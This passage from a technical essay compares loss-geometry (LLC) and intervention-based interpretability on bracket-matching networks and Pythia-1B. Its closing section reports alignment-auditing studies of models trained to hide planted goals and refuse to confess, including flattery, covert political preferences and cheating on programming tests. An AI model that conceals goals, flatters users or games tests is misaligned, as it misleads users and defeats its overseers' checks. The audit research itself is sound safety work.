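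A repeat of the study used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same result as moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is the hierarchical rule. The two rules disagree on "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does". Networks with a head that attended to the main clause's auxiliary were more likely to move the right verb in such sentences, but ablating that head had almost no effect on which verb they moved. Across the two tasks, some heads that predicted the hierarchical rule supported it, some opposed it and some made no measurable difference.

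### Swapping between training strings

Li and colleagues used only ablations. The following worked example, which is not a published result, shows how an interchange intervention could in principle distinguish the two rules without using any left-out string. Suppose an idealised Nested network computes two intermediate values: E, whether the counts are equal, and V, whether there is a violation anywhere. It outputs True if E is true and V is false. An idealised Equal-Count network computes the same values but outputs True whenever E is true, regardless of V.

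Suppose the base is `(())`, the source is `())())`, both training strings, and we swap only V. The patched run has equal counts and a violation. The Nested network changes its answer to False, while the Equal-Count network still answers True.

No training string has this combination of values. In earlier examples, such mixed states were a reason to distrust a patching result, because no possible input could produce them. Here the left-out strings do produce this combination, so the patched run simulates a run on an input that the researcher doesn't have.

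V is hard to find in a trained network. The sign-matching heads show that attention to violations may not have the role it appears to have. The theorem by Sutter and colleagues also implies that, with unrestricted alignment maps, both rules would fit either network on the training strings if the network meets the theorem's conditions.

### Why the posterior prefers a lower LLC

Wang and Murfet used Bayesian inference to study the same choice between rules. The free energy F of a region of parameters is the negative logarithm of its unnormalised posterior probability, so a lower free energy means a higher probability.

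The formula for F follows from the volume law in the opening section. Suppose the best parameters in a region have average loss L on n training examples. Other parameters in the region, with loss gap K, are less probable by a factor of about e^(−nK). This factor is close to 1 if K is far below 1/n and close to 0 if K is far above it. The region's total probability is therefore roughly e^(−nL) times the volume of parameters with K below 1/n. By the volume law, this volume is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm gives the expression from the comparison of the keeper and the eraser:

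F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m−1) log log n,

up to a term that stays bounded as n grows.

If two solutions have the same loss, the nL terms cancel, and the solution with the lower λ has the lower free energy once n is large enough. Li and colleagues' training set has 200,000 distinct strings, so log n is about 12.2. An LLC difference of 2 changes the free energy by about 24.4, or odds of about 40 billion to one.

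The LLC difference decides between the classifiers only if their losses are very nearly equal. At the same n, a loss difference of only 0.00012 per string would cancel an LLC difference of 2. The formula is also exact only in the limit of unlimited data. The post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that the formula's errors can be very large for networks with many parameters and a finite dataset.

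### Choosing strings by their effect on the LLC

The formula suggests a way to control which rule a network learns, which is to change the training data so that the unwanted solution has a higher LLC. Wang and Murfet looked for suitable strings using susceptibilities of the whole network, which estimate how its LLC would change if a given string became slightly more common. Write χ_N(x) for the susceptibility of a Nested solution to the string x, and χ_E(x) for that of an Equal-Count solution. To favour Nested, the smallest effective change to the data gives each string extra weight in proportion to

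χ_E(x) − χ_N(x).

This holds exactly if the two solutions' lists of susceptibilities are uncorrelated and equal in overall size. Otherwise it is an approximation.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 30 of Li and colleagues' networks to 1,024 training strings. They averaged the susceptibilities over the three networks with the highest accuracy on the left-out strings (about 0.91 each) and, separately, over the three with the lowest (0.111, 0.001 and 0). They then picked out the strings for which the two averages differed most in each direction.

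The strings that were most "hard for Nested", meaning that they should raise the LLC of Nested relative to that of Equal-Count, were typically well-formed strings followed by two extra closing brackets, such as `(())()))`. Wang and Murfet call these strings "almost nested". The most extreme strings in the other direction were well formed but had no obvious pattern, so Wang and Murfet used ill-formed strings that were nearly as extreme. These "almost equal" strings, such as `))(())()`, have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and their running count is below zero at least as often as above it.

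They generated thousands more strings of each kind and built two new training sets. In Almost Nested, 36,600 almost nested strings replaced the same number of the original 100,000 ill-formed strings. In Almost Equal, four copies each of 19,000 almost equal strings replaced 67,100 of the original ill-formed strings. Both rules reject all the added strings, so both still fit the data perfectly.

### A hundred networks for each dataset

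Wang and Murfet first estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on all three datasets, without retraining them. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean accuracy of new networks on left-out strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Higher for Nested | Higher for Nested, almost none for Equal-Count | 0.004 |
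| Almost Equal | Higher for Equal-Count | Lower for both, especially Nested | 0.497 |

Almost Nested worked as planned, and all 100 networks trained on it learned Equal-Count. Almost Equal led more networks to learn Nested than the original data did, but the prediction about the LLC failed. The added strings were supposed to make Equal-Count more complex, but instead they made Nested simpler. The LLC fell much further for Nested than for Equal-Count, so the difference between the two rules still changed in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the prediction may have failed because the change was too large, since susceptibilities describe very small changes to the data and Almost Equal replaced about two-thirds of the ill-formed strings.

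The strings suggest another explanation, which is not in the paper. In `(())()))`, only the last two brackets are violations, so a network that detects violations has little evidence to use. In `))(())()`, seven of the eight brackets are violations. For a network that compares counts, the difference is two in both cases. Almost nested strings should therefore be hard for Nested networks and almost equal strings easy for them, as the LLC estimates showed. Choosing strings by their number of violations alone would test whether the susceptibilities were necessary, as a control without any geometry would for the induction circuit.

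If training picked each solution with its posterior probability, an LLC difference of only about 0.06 would make one rule twice as likely as the other, ignoring the smaller terms in the formula. A larger difference would make nearly every network learn the same rule. That happened with Almost Nested, but the original data gave a mixture of both rules. The mixture could mean that the LLCs are almost equal, that the bounded term matters, or that each network stays near whichever solution it reaches first. Networks that vary only in their random seed differ widely, which fits the last possibility.

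### Fixed weights and changing estimates

The 15 existing networks had different LLC estimates on different datasets although their weights never changed, as did the induction heads measured on the Pile and on code. But the outcome of a single interchange intervention depends only on the weights, the two strings and the units swapped, although a summary such as interchange intervention accuracy also depends on how often each string occurs.

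This experiment probably changed the estimate rather than the exact LLC. Almost nested strings already made up about 0.5% of randomly generated strings, and almost equal strings about 3.7%, so the new datasets mainly changed how common they were. If a network fits every string as well as possible, and no string's frequency changes by more than a factor of ten, then the loss gap at any nearby parameters also changes by at most a factor of ten. That can change the constant in the volume law but not the exponent λ.

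The estimates can still change, because the sampler works at a fixed temperature and pulls the parameters back towards their trained values. For example, a single weight u with loss gap u² has λ = 1/2. At the settings Wang and Murfet used for the bracket networks, its estimate would be 100/700, or about 0.14. If the strings that u affects became twice as common, the loss gap would be 2u² and the estimate would rise to 200/900, or about 0.22, with λ still 1/2. This calculation is not in the paper. Such changes can matter for a finite dataset, where the posterior depends on more than the exponent, but they don't follow from the λ log n term alone.

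The networks also compute the same function only on strings like those used in training. Over all strings, Nested and Equal-Count are different functions, whereas the Clock and the Pizza are two mechanisms for one function. The case resembles the small network whose second input was always zero in training, except that nothing that happened in that network on training inputs could reveal the unused weight. The two bracket rules process training strings differently, and both research groups found signs of this without using the left-out strings. Adding almost nested strings raised the LLC estimates of Nested networks and hardly affected those of Equal-Count networks, so the size of the rise might identify a network's rule. Li and colleagues tested their predictor on new networks in their work on attention heads, but Wang and Murfet did not do this with the LLC rise.

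### From the posterior to gradient descent

The free-energy formula concerns Bayesian inference, but Li and colleagues' networks, like nearly all neural networks, were trained by a form of gradient descent. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent finds the solutions that the posterior favours. They call this a hypothesis and offer their retraining results as further evidence for it.

They cite earlier evidence from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, 2020), which studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), or gradient descent on small random batches of data. For a range of networks and datasets, the study estimated how likely SGD was to arrive at a given function and how probable that function was under the posterior. The two probabilities were closely correlated, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size and learning rate.

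The post *my impression of singular learning theory* says that SGD may favour broad regions of low loss, but that there is no apparent mechanism that would attract it to the singular points where several such regions meet. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes a mechanism that pulls gradient descent with added random noise from less singular parts of the zero-loss set towards more singular ones. LLC samplers use this kind of process, but the noise in ordinary SGD has a different form.

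In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. They predict that SGD's solutions follow the posterior once it is corrected for how accessible each region is. To test this, they trained many identical networks on a toy dataset, grouped the solutions into clusters and compared the size of each cluster with its approximate posterior probability. SGD favoured one cluster more than the posterior did, but the corrected distribution matched SGD's almost exactly. However, they chose the scale of the correction by checking how well the predicted distribution fitted SGD's solutions. Their theory also assumes that training settles into a steady state, and doesn't fully cover adaptive methods such as Adam.

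The strongest version of the assumption is that training draws a random sample from the posterior. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, this is probably false for real networks. Even gradient descent with suitable added noise, which in principle samples from the posterior, would take unrealistically long to do so.

The amount of training data may also matter. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared networks trained by gradient descent with randomly chosen networks that fit the same training images perfectly. The trained networks did better on new images, but their advantage generally shrank as the number of training images rose from 30 to 600. If this trend continued to 200,000 examples, it would support Wang and Murfet's argument, but the experiments used far fewer examples and networks whose weights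 could take only two values.

A more direct test would use the bracket task itself. Researchers could sample networks from the posterior for each of the three datasets, count how many follow each rule, and compare the proportions with those among the 100 trained networks. The sampler would have to move freely between the two solutions, but the samplers used for LLC estimates stay close to one solution.

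## A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B measured both ways

Unlike the small, single-task bracket classifiers in the previous section, Pythia-1B is a general language model with about a billion parameters. It learned to match brackets to some extent from the code and other text in the Pile. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, used this ability to compare interventions with loss geometry for each component at all 154 published training checkpoints. They identified the circuit using only interventions, so the geometry could not influence which components they included.

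### A circuit found by interventions

Most of the test strings contain four types of bracket, nested at most 16 deep. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the model should predict the partner of the most recent bracket that is still open. After `( [ ( )`, for example, it should predict `]`. A simple program can do this with a stack, a list that gains an entry at each opening bracket and loses its latest entry at each closing one. The program gives the stack's exact contents at every position, so researchers know which variables to look for in the network.

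At the end of training, Pythia-1B's most probable next token is the correct closing bracket at 59.5% of these positions. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets, it gives the correct one the highest probability 86% of the time.

Pythia-1B has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of ordinary neurons), for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues zero-ablated each component in turn. They also restored components one by one to an ablated model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. They then used attention patterns, probes and path patching to help assign roles to 26 components in five stages. As before, head 7:4 means head 4 of layer 7.

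1. The MLP and all eight heads of layer 0 encode the current token.
2. The MLPs of layers 1 to 5 and heads 1:1, 2:1 and 2:5 update the stack.
3. Heads 7:2, 7:4, 7:5, 9:4 and 14:1 read off which type of bracket has to close next.
4. The MLP of layer 11 turns that type into a closing bracket.
5. The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 adjust the final prediction.

The strongest evidence for this account comes from removing the model's representation of the stack. Ji and colleagues found 24 directions in activation space that encode which places in the stack are occupied and by which type of bracket. Removing these directions from the outputs of the second-stage components cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%. When they removed the three answer-encoding directions from 15 components, accuracy fell to 39.3%.

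They also tried the reverse, keeping only the directions for the token, the stack, the position and the answer in 24 components. The model retained 76% of its preference for the correct bracket. This result is weaker evidence, because the model retained 90% when they instead kept the leading principal components, which have no assigned meaning.

All these tests remove information. The experiment closest to an interchange intervention was on head 14:1, which attends to the matching opening bracket. The researchers replaced the information the head uses to identify that bracket with information from another string, which had a different type of bracket at the same position. They measured the head's attention rather than the model's prediction, and average attention to that position fell from 0.18 to 0.06.

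Some heads change roles during training. In tests with two types of bracket, removing head 7:4 hurt performance at step 1,000 but slightly improved it by the end of training, while removing head 7:2 made almost no difference at step 1,000 but mattered by the end. The comparisons below still use the same list of 26 components at every checkpoint.

### From parameter changes to patches

A component affects the rest of a network only through its output. If a component multiplies its input x by a single weight a, raising a by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the output when x is 1 and 0.2 when x is 2. Activation patching can add the same amounts to the outputs without changing the weight. Later components then receive the same values as they would if the weight had changed, so the network makes the same predictions. Ji and colleagues prove this for any change to a component's parameters, if the patch covers every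 position in the text. When they tested this on Pythia-1B, patching reproduced the predictions of the model with changed parameters exactly for an MLP and almost exactly for an attention head.

Many patches match no parameter change, so the converse fails. With 1 as the base input and 2 as the source, an interchange intervention doubles the component's output. Swapping the two inputs makes the intervention halve the output instead, and no single new value of the parameter a does both. Zero-ablation does match a parameter change, because setting a component's output weights to zero removes its output, but this change is large and loss geometry concerns small ones. The equivalence therefore leaves out most of the interchange interventions that the interventional criterion relies on.

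The second theoretical result links the LLC to the model's responses. Ji and colleagues list how changes to a component's parameters alter the log-odds of every prediction on a fixed set of inputs. The rank r of this response map is the number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can move the predictions. If r is the same at every point near the trained parameters, then the component's refined LLC (its LLC with the rest of the network frozen) is

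λ = r/2.

To prove this, they define the loss gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the trained model's own predictions and show that it lies between two fixed multiples of the sum of the squared responses. If the rank is constant, r coordinates determine all the responses. The loss gap then behaves like a sum of r squares, as it did in the XOR networks, and each square contributes 1/2.

The condition can hold for a whole network and fail for one component. In an example from the paper, the loss gap is K = (y + x²)². When x and y can both vary, the rank is 1 everywhere and λ is 1/2. If we freeze y at 0, the loss gap becomes x⁴ and λ is 1/4. The response x² has rank 0 at the trained point and rank 1 at nearby points, so the formula gives the wrong λ with either rank. Refined LLCs always freeze the rest of the network, so they can involve singularities that the whole network lacks.

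Where the rank r is constant, a suitable change of coordinates turns the loss gap into exactly a sum of r squares. Any two components with the same r therefore have equal germs, once we add dead coordinates to the smaller one. The paper does not draw this consequence, which means that the germ measures only how many independent constraints the predictions place on a component.

### Trace, gain and count

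Near the trained parameters, the loss gap in any direction is about half the curvature times the squared distance. The Fisher information is the matrix that contains these curvatures. It says how fast the model's predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. A head in Pythia-1B has about 2 million parameters and an MLP about 34 million, so Ji and colleagues summarise the matrix in three ways:

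- The Fisher trace adds up the curvature in all directions. It measures how much a small random change to the component's weights affects the predictions on average.
- The gain Fisher is the curvature in a single direction, which turns the component's whole output up or down.
- The count of constrained directions adds about 1/2 for every direction whose curvature is well above a chosen threshold, and almost nothing for the rest.

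Suppose a component has three directions with curvatures 4, 1 and 0.0000001, and the threshold is 0.000001. The trace is 5 and the count is about 1.05. If the largest curvature grows from 4 to 40, the trace rises to 41 and the count hardly changes.

Of the three, the count comes closest to λ, because it would equal r/2 if every nonzero curvature were far above the threshold. But in Pythia-1B, lowering the threshold by a factor of ten multiplied the count by about four, and the count showed no sign of levelling off. The curvatures spread over all sizes without a gap, so the measurements don't give any component a definite rank.

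### Agreement at the end of training

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated the LLC of all 144 components with a sampler that they kept close to the trained weights. They then ranked the components by this estimate and by the effect of zero-ablation, measured as the divergence between the intact and the ablated model's predictions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 across all components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs.

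The estimates ranked the components almost exactly as the Fisher trace did (correlation 0.997), so the 0.64 correlation reflects total curvature more than the exponent λ. The effect of units also supports this, because rescaling the weights changes the total curvature but cannot change λ. In the main comparison, the researchers scaled each random change to the typical size of the weights in its matrix. When they instead moved all weights by the same small absolute amount, the correlation rose to 0.86.

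On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads alone it was slightly negative. This test had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the researchers had not looked for a circuit in natural text. Removing the stack directions lowered accuracy there from 83.6% to 58.2%, so they do matter. Weakening each component's output by 1% gave a correlation of only 0.19, so the disagreement is not simply due to ablation being too large a change to compare with local geometry. With equal absolute changes to all weights, the correlation on natural text was 0.56, so both the data and the units affect how well the two methods agree.

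### Agreement during training

A harder test is whether geometry and ablation effects change together. Ji and colleagues correlated the changes in the two from each checkpoint to the next, after removing what the model's overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step could predict. The table gives the median correlation over components. For the last column, they paired each component's geometry with the median ablation effect across the model instead of the component's own effect.

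| Measure | All 144 components | 26 in the circuit | 118 others | Paired with the model-wide trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.13 |

The Fisher trace follows the model-wide trend almost as well as it follows the component's own ablation effect. Some of the association is specific to the component, because pairing its trace with the ablation effect of a random other component gave only 0.26. But most of the 0.51 association reflects changes shared across the whole model.

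Another experiment helps explain this. The researchers built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one, and measured how much each group of weights contributed to the change in a component's Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, the weights before it for 35%, and the weights after it for 44%. Two components with identical weights can therefore have different geometry in different networks. Their ablation effects can also differ, because both geometry and ablation effects depend on what the rest of the network does with a component's output.

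The gain Fisher follows ablation closely and is specific to the component, but it is hardly independent evidence, because it measures how strongly the predictions respond to turning a component's output down by a few per cent, which is a weak ablation. Accounting for the gain Fisher reduces the association between the Fisher trace and ablation to almost nothing (0.07).

The count tracks the ablation effects of the 118 components outside the circuit but not those of the 26 inside it, and this holds for heads and MLPs separately. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component gains influence by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain. A simple model shows why a count misses this. Suppose the output is sθ plus noise of variance 1, and the trained value of θ is 1. The loss gap is s²(θ − 1)²/2, so the LLC, λ, is 1/2 for every nonzero s. Setting θ to zero raises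 the loss by s²/2, so increasing s from 1 to 10 raises the ablation effect a hundredfold, from 0.5 to 50, without changing the LLC.

### Redundant heads

Ablating one component at a time can hide a function that several components share. Some language models, for instance, have backup heads that take over when a researcher removes the head that normally does the job. In Pythia-1B at training step 32,000, removing all eight heads of layer 0 together lowered the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, but the drops from removing each head alone added up to only 0.08. By the end of training, the two figures were 1.56 and 1.33, so the heads had become much less redundant.

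Changes in the sum of the eight Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of the single ablation effects (0.71) but not with changes in the effect of removing all eight (0.03). Ji and colleagues measured the single ablations by the divergence in predictions and the joint ablation by the drop in preference, which exaggerates the contrast. When both are measured by the drop in preference, the correlations are 0.22 and 0.03, and their margins of error overlap.

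Ablation and the LLC can both miss a function that components share if each component is measured separately. In another of the paper's examples, the output is a + b − ab, and a and b are both 1 after training. Setting either to zero leaves the output at 1, unlike the split unit, whose ablation halved the output. Setting both to zero gives 0. If u and v are the changes in a and b from their trained values, the squared error is u²v². With v frozen at 0, the error is zero for every u, so a has a refined LLC of 0, and so does b. The LLC of the two together is 1/2, so both methods detect the function when a and b are treated as a group.

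For the layer 0 heads, the joint LLC estimate at the end of training was 3.90, or 5.8% below the sum of the eight separate estimates. The theory predicts such a shortfall when heads constrain the same predictions. But at step 32,000, when ablation showed far more redundancy, the shortfall was only about 2%. This is probably because the estimates are nearly proportional to the Fisher trace, and the traces of separate components always add up exactly to the joint trace, so the estimates can reflect little redundancy.

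### How far the usual sampler moves the weights

Researchers already apply LLC sampling to models with billions of parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses samples around a trained reward model (a model that scores answers according to people's preferences) to correct biases such as a preference for long answers. The argument for sampling is that a bias concerns how the model computes its score, and that the local geometry of the loss reflects this computation. This argument depends on the samples staying close to the trained model.

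Ji and colleagues found that the usual samples are not local in Pythia-1B. They defined a region that preserves the model's predictions, where accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, loss by at most 0.1, and each weight matrix by at most half its typical size. They ran Lau and colleagues' sampler on five components and the whole model, at four checkpoints. With the standard software's default settings, all 48 runs ended outside the region. Even with the smaller of two step sizes, the weights had typically moved by three times their usual size.

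The random noise in the sampler causes this. After 160 steps at the smaller step size, noise alone moves each weight by about 0.04. The loss typically contributed well below 1% as much as the noise to each step, but this was still enough to improve the model on the test strings, because the model was not at a minimum of the task loss. As a result, at least 21 of the 24 estimates at this step size were negative, although λ cannot be negative. In a separate sweep with a much weaker pull towards the trained weights, the whole model's loss on closing brackets rose from 1.4 to 10.6, about as bad as guessing at random from the vocabulary.

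A stronger pull doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights within about 5% of their typical size would require a strength of about 700,000, at which the pull overwhelms the loss and the samples reflect little except the pull. Published strengths are far lower, at 0.01 in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), 300 in the work of Urdshals and colleagues, and 10,000 in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026). These studies use different models and step sizes, so whether their samples preserved the predictions can't be judged from the strengths alone.

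*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) had already reported that the sampler's estimates are probably biased by an amount that depends on the step size. Cullen and colleagues had also varied only the sampler's settings on one trained network and found that the estimate changed steadily with the logarithm of the pull's strength.

The criticism has partial answers. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) acknowledge that existing proofs of convergence don't cover such samplers on networks like these. They tested five samplers on deep linear networks, whose true LLC is known, and found that the samplers recovered useful information about the local geometry. The best one adjusts the step size for each weight. Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler of this kind, whereas Ji and colleagues tested the plain version. The adjusted sampler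 may do better on Pythia-1B, but success on linear networks doesn't establish that.

A second answer comes from compression. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights of Pythia models to fewer and fewer distinct values, and recorded how coarse the rounding could be before the loss rose by 0.5. In theory, a model with a higher LLC needs finer rounding. The required fineness rose linearly with the LLC estimate over a long stretch of training, with an R² of 0.98, so a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation. They regard this as an independent check on the estimates, although they describe serious unsolved problems with the sampler. The high R² is weaker evidence than it appears, because both quantities rise during training, and two steadily rising quantities easily give a high R². They also left some checkpoints out of the fits. A loss increase of 0.5 lowers the typical probability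 of the correct next token by about 40%, so the check concerns a much wider neighbourhood than the one in which predictions are preserved.

The wider neighbourhood may be the right one to study. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) notes that researchers choose temperatures at which the sampler behaves well. Urdshals and colleagues say the same paper proves that temperature sets the resolution at which we see the loss landscape. On this view, a sampler that ranges widely gives a coarse picture that can still be informative.

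The data from Pythia-1B partly support this. Estimates from the wide-ranging sampler correlated with how well a linear probe could read the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket (0.46 after the usual adjustments), and none of the local measures did. But changes in the estimates and in probe performance between neighbouring checkpoints were unrelated (0.02). Within the region where predictions are preserved, the loss was almost perfectly quadratic, and fourth-order terms typically made up less than 0.1% of the estimate. When the sampler leaves that region, its estimates therefore reflect more than local curvature, but they no longer describe the geometry at the trained parameters.

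### What a ranking shows about identity

A rank correlation compares two orderings of the components in one model, so even a perfect correlation would not show whether two mechanisms are the same. Components with similar values can have different functions, as with the heads of the two-layer model, and could even have opposing effects. The MLPs of layers 13 to 15 write evidence against the correct closing bracket, and removing the answer directions from any one of them raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The ablation score and the Fisher trace measure only the size of an effect, so a component that helps and one that hinders can have the same values on both.

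The correlation of 0.64 is high enough to help a researcher decide which components to examine first, at least on the artificial strings. If the components that matter most under ablation had been scattered at random through the geometric ranking, equal geometry would be a poor reason to expect equal mechanisms. That still wouldn't refute the geometric criterion, because two networks with the same mechanism could match on both measures.

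Ji and colleagues also construct a family of models that separates the two criteria. Each model has two components, and a and b are the changes in the strength of their outputs, so that a = −1 removes the first component and b = −1 removes the second. The loss gap is

K = log cosh a + log cosh b + log cosh(κab),

where κ says how strongly the components interact. For small t, log cosh t is close to t²/2, so the interaction appears only as a fourth-order term. For every κ, the models have the same predictions at a = b = 0, the same Fisher matrix and λ = 1. Their germs are equal too, because the loss curves upwards in both directions. Removing either component alone always raises the loss by 0.43. Removing both raises it by 0.87 if κ is 0 and by 2.19 if κ is 2. The geometric criterion counts the two models as the same even in its strict form, and a joint ablation tells them apart.

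The interaction can still be measured at a small but finite distance from the trained weights. In Pythia-1B, these measurements for 43 pairs of circuit components correlated with the part of the joint ablation effect that single ablations don't explain. The correlations were 0.14 to 0.16 on three new sets of strings, compared with about 0.05 for matched control pairs, so the association is weak but specific to the circuit.

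The theory also permits a stricter geometric comparison, in which the list of responses includes the model's predictions under chosen interventions. The loss gap then rises whenever a parameter change alters any of these predictions. Two networks with the same ordinary outputs but different reactions to an ablation could then have different geometry, but their germs would differ only if the networks had different numbers of independent constraints or if the rank were not constant in at least one of them. Ji and colleagues measured only the geometry of ordinary predictions.

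## Which criterion an alignment audit needs

An alignment audit is an examination of whether a model has aims or behaviours that ordinary tests miss. A model may give good answers on every test, but its developer still has to decide whether to release it, retrain it or restrict its use. The right decision can depend on how the model produces those answers, so an audit raises questions about the identity of mechanisms. Four of them call for different evidence:

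- Does the mechanism behind the good test answers also run in deployment?
- Did further training remove an unwanted mechanism, or only its visible output?
- Do findings about one model carry over to another?
- Does the model contain a mechanism that no test input triggers?

### Audits of planted behaviours

Researchers test auditing methods on models in which they have planted a hidden goal, because nobody can say in advance which hidden goals, if any, an ordinary model has. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), the target was a language model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The auditor was an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It could chat with the target, search the target's training data and use interpretability tools.

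The agent found the goal in 13% of single runs. It tended to fix on an early guess, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams had found the goal in the same game. The agent's success depended mainly on interpretability tools and on searching the training data by meaning. In one example, it used interpretability to guess that a target recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed the guess. But Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the success rates may be too high.

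AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as constant flattery or a hidden preference for one country's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that display it or on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. The method that also penalised confessions directly worked better.

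The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues tested ordinary chat alone and with each of 12 added tools, using 16 runs per target. The table gives some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues raw text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
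| Target writes the user's next message, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Target completes an answer begun for it, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Five of the tools read or change activations. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. One of the successes was with a model that quietly opposes AI regulation. Chat alone exposed it in one of 16 runs, features from a sparse autoencoder in eight, and generated prompts in 15.

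A tool could also produce the right evidence without helping the agent. In a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing in the expected test results, the autoencoder found features about the input and output format of programming contests, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering, which adds to the activations a direction associated with honest answers, was harmful because the steered targets often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agents followed these false leads.

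None of the 12 tools measures loss geometry or makes interchange interventions. AuditBench scores an auditor for naming a behaviour, and well-chosen prompts work better for this than access to the model's internals. Someone who only wants to know whether a model flatters its users may need neither criterion. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually, so natural cases could be harder to audit.

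### The case for geometry

Training data seldom single out one solution. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues explain in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that many parameter settings can fit the data and perform on tests equally well, yet solve the problem in different ways and behave differently in new situations. They attribute these differences to internal algorithms and representations, and conclude that testing alone can't give assurances about a model that many people will use.

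Most alignment techniques influence a model's algorithms by changing its training data. Developers fine-tune the model on selected examples, or train it on people's preferences between answers. The data shape the loss landscape, and training on that landscape produces a structure that nobody specified directly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that aligning models this way requires knowing how data shape structure and how structure determines generalisation. They propose singular learning theory as one foundation for that knowledge.

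Under the free-energy formula, the posterior may put more weight on a simpler solution even if the intended behaviour fits the data slightly better. Suppose the intended solution's loss is lower by 0.001 per example but its LLC is higher by 100. If the smaller terms in the formula cancel, the simpler solution gets more weight as long as n/log n is below 100/0.001, or 100,000, where n is the number of examples. This holds up to about 1.4 million examples. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a shortcut that satisfies most of the training data could well be simpler than the intended behaviour.

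Their evidence that this happens outside Bayesian theory comes from small transformers trained on linear regression problems. The networks first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then settled on a memorising one with a higher LLC. This order fits the theory, although here the simpler solution was the one most people would want.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also answer two objections. The first is that practical methods have worked so far without much theory. They reply that steam engines also began with tinkering, but that engineers needed thermodynamics once they pushed engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. The second is that the necessary understanding may be out of reach. They accept that this is quite plausible for the degree of understanding that safety requires, and reply only that scientists have often solved problems that seemed impossible.

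The first half of this argument is strong, but it supports any method of looking inside models, including interventional ones. The case for geometric methods in particular also assumes that the local shape of the loss reflects the algorithm and that training roughly follows the posterior.

In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) says that successful interpretability should, at a minimum, distinguish a deceptive model from an aligned one when the two behave identically in training. He presents susceptibilities as a start. They describe how a model responds to small changes in the training data. Larger changes would need higher-order terms, but he hopes that a few will be enough. In deployment, however, the weights stay fixed and the inputs change, possibly by a great deal, so an auditor can't read deployment behaviour directly from a susceptibility.

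### The case for interventions

An auditor wants to know what causes a behaviour and what would change it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding in similarly practical terms. Someone understands how a network makes decisions if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

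Interventions are directly relevant to controlling a model. If removing a component stops an unwanted behaviour on a set of inputs, the developer knows one way to stop it on those inputs. The result applies to the weights the developer will deploy and doesn't depend on any theory of training. Most geometric measures are less useful for deciding what to do. In Pythia-1B, for example, the Fisher trace could have the same value for a component that helped predict the correct bracket and one that hindered that prediction.

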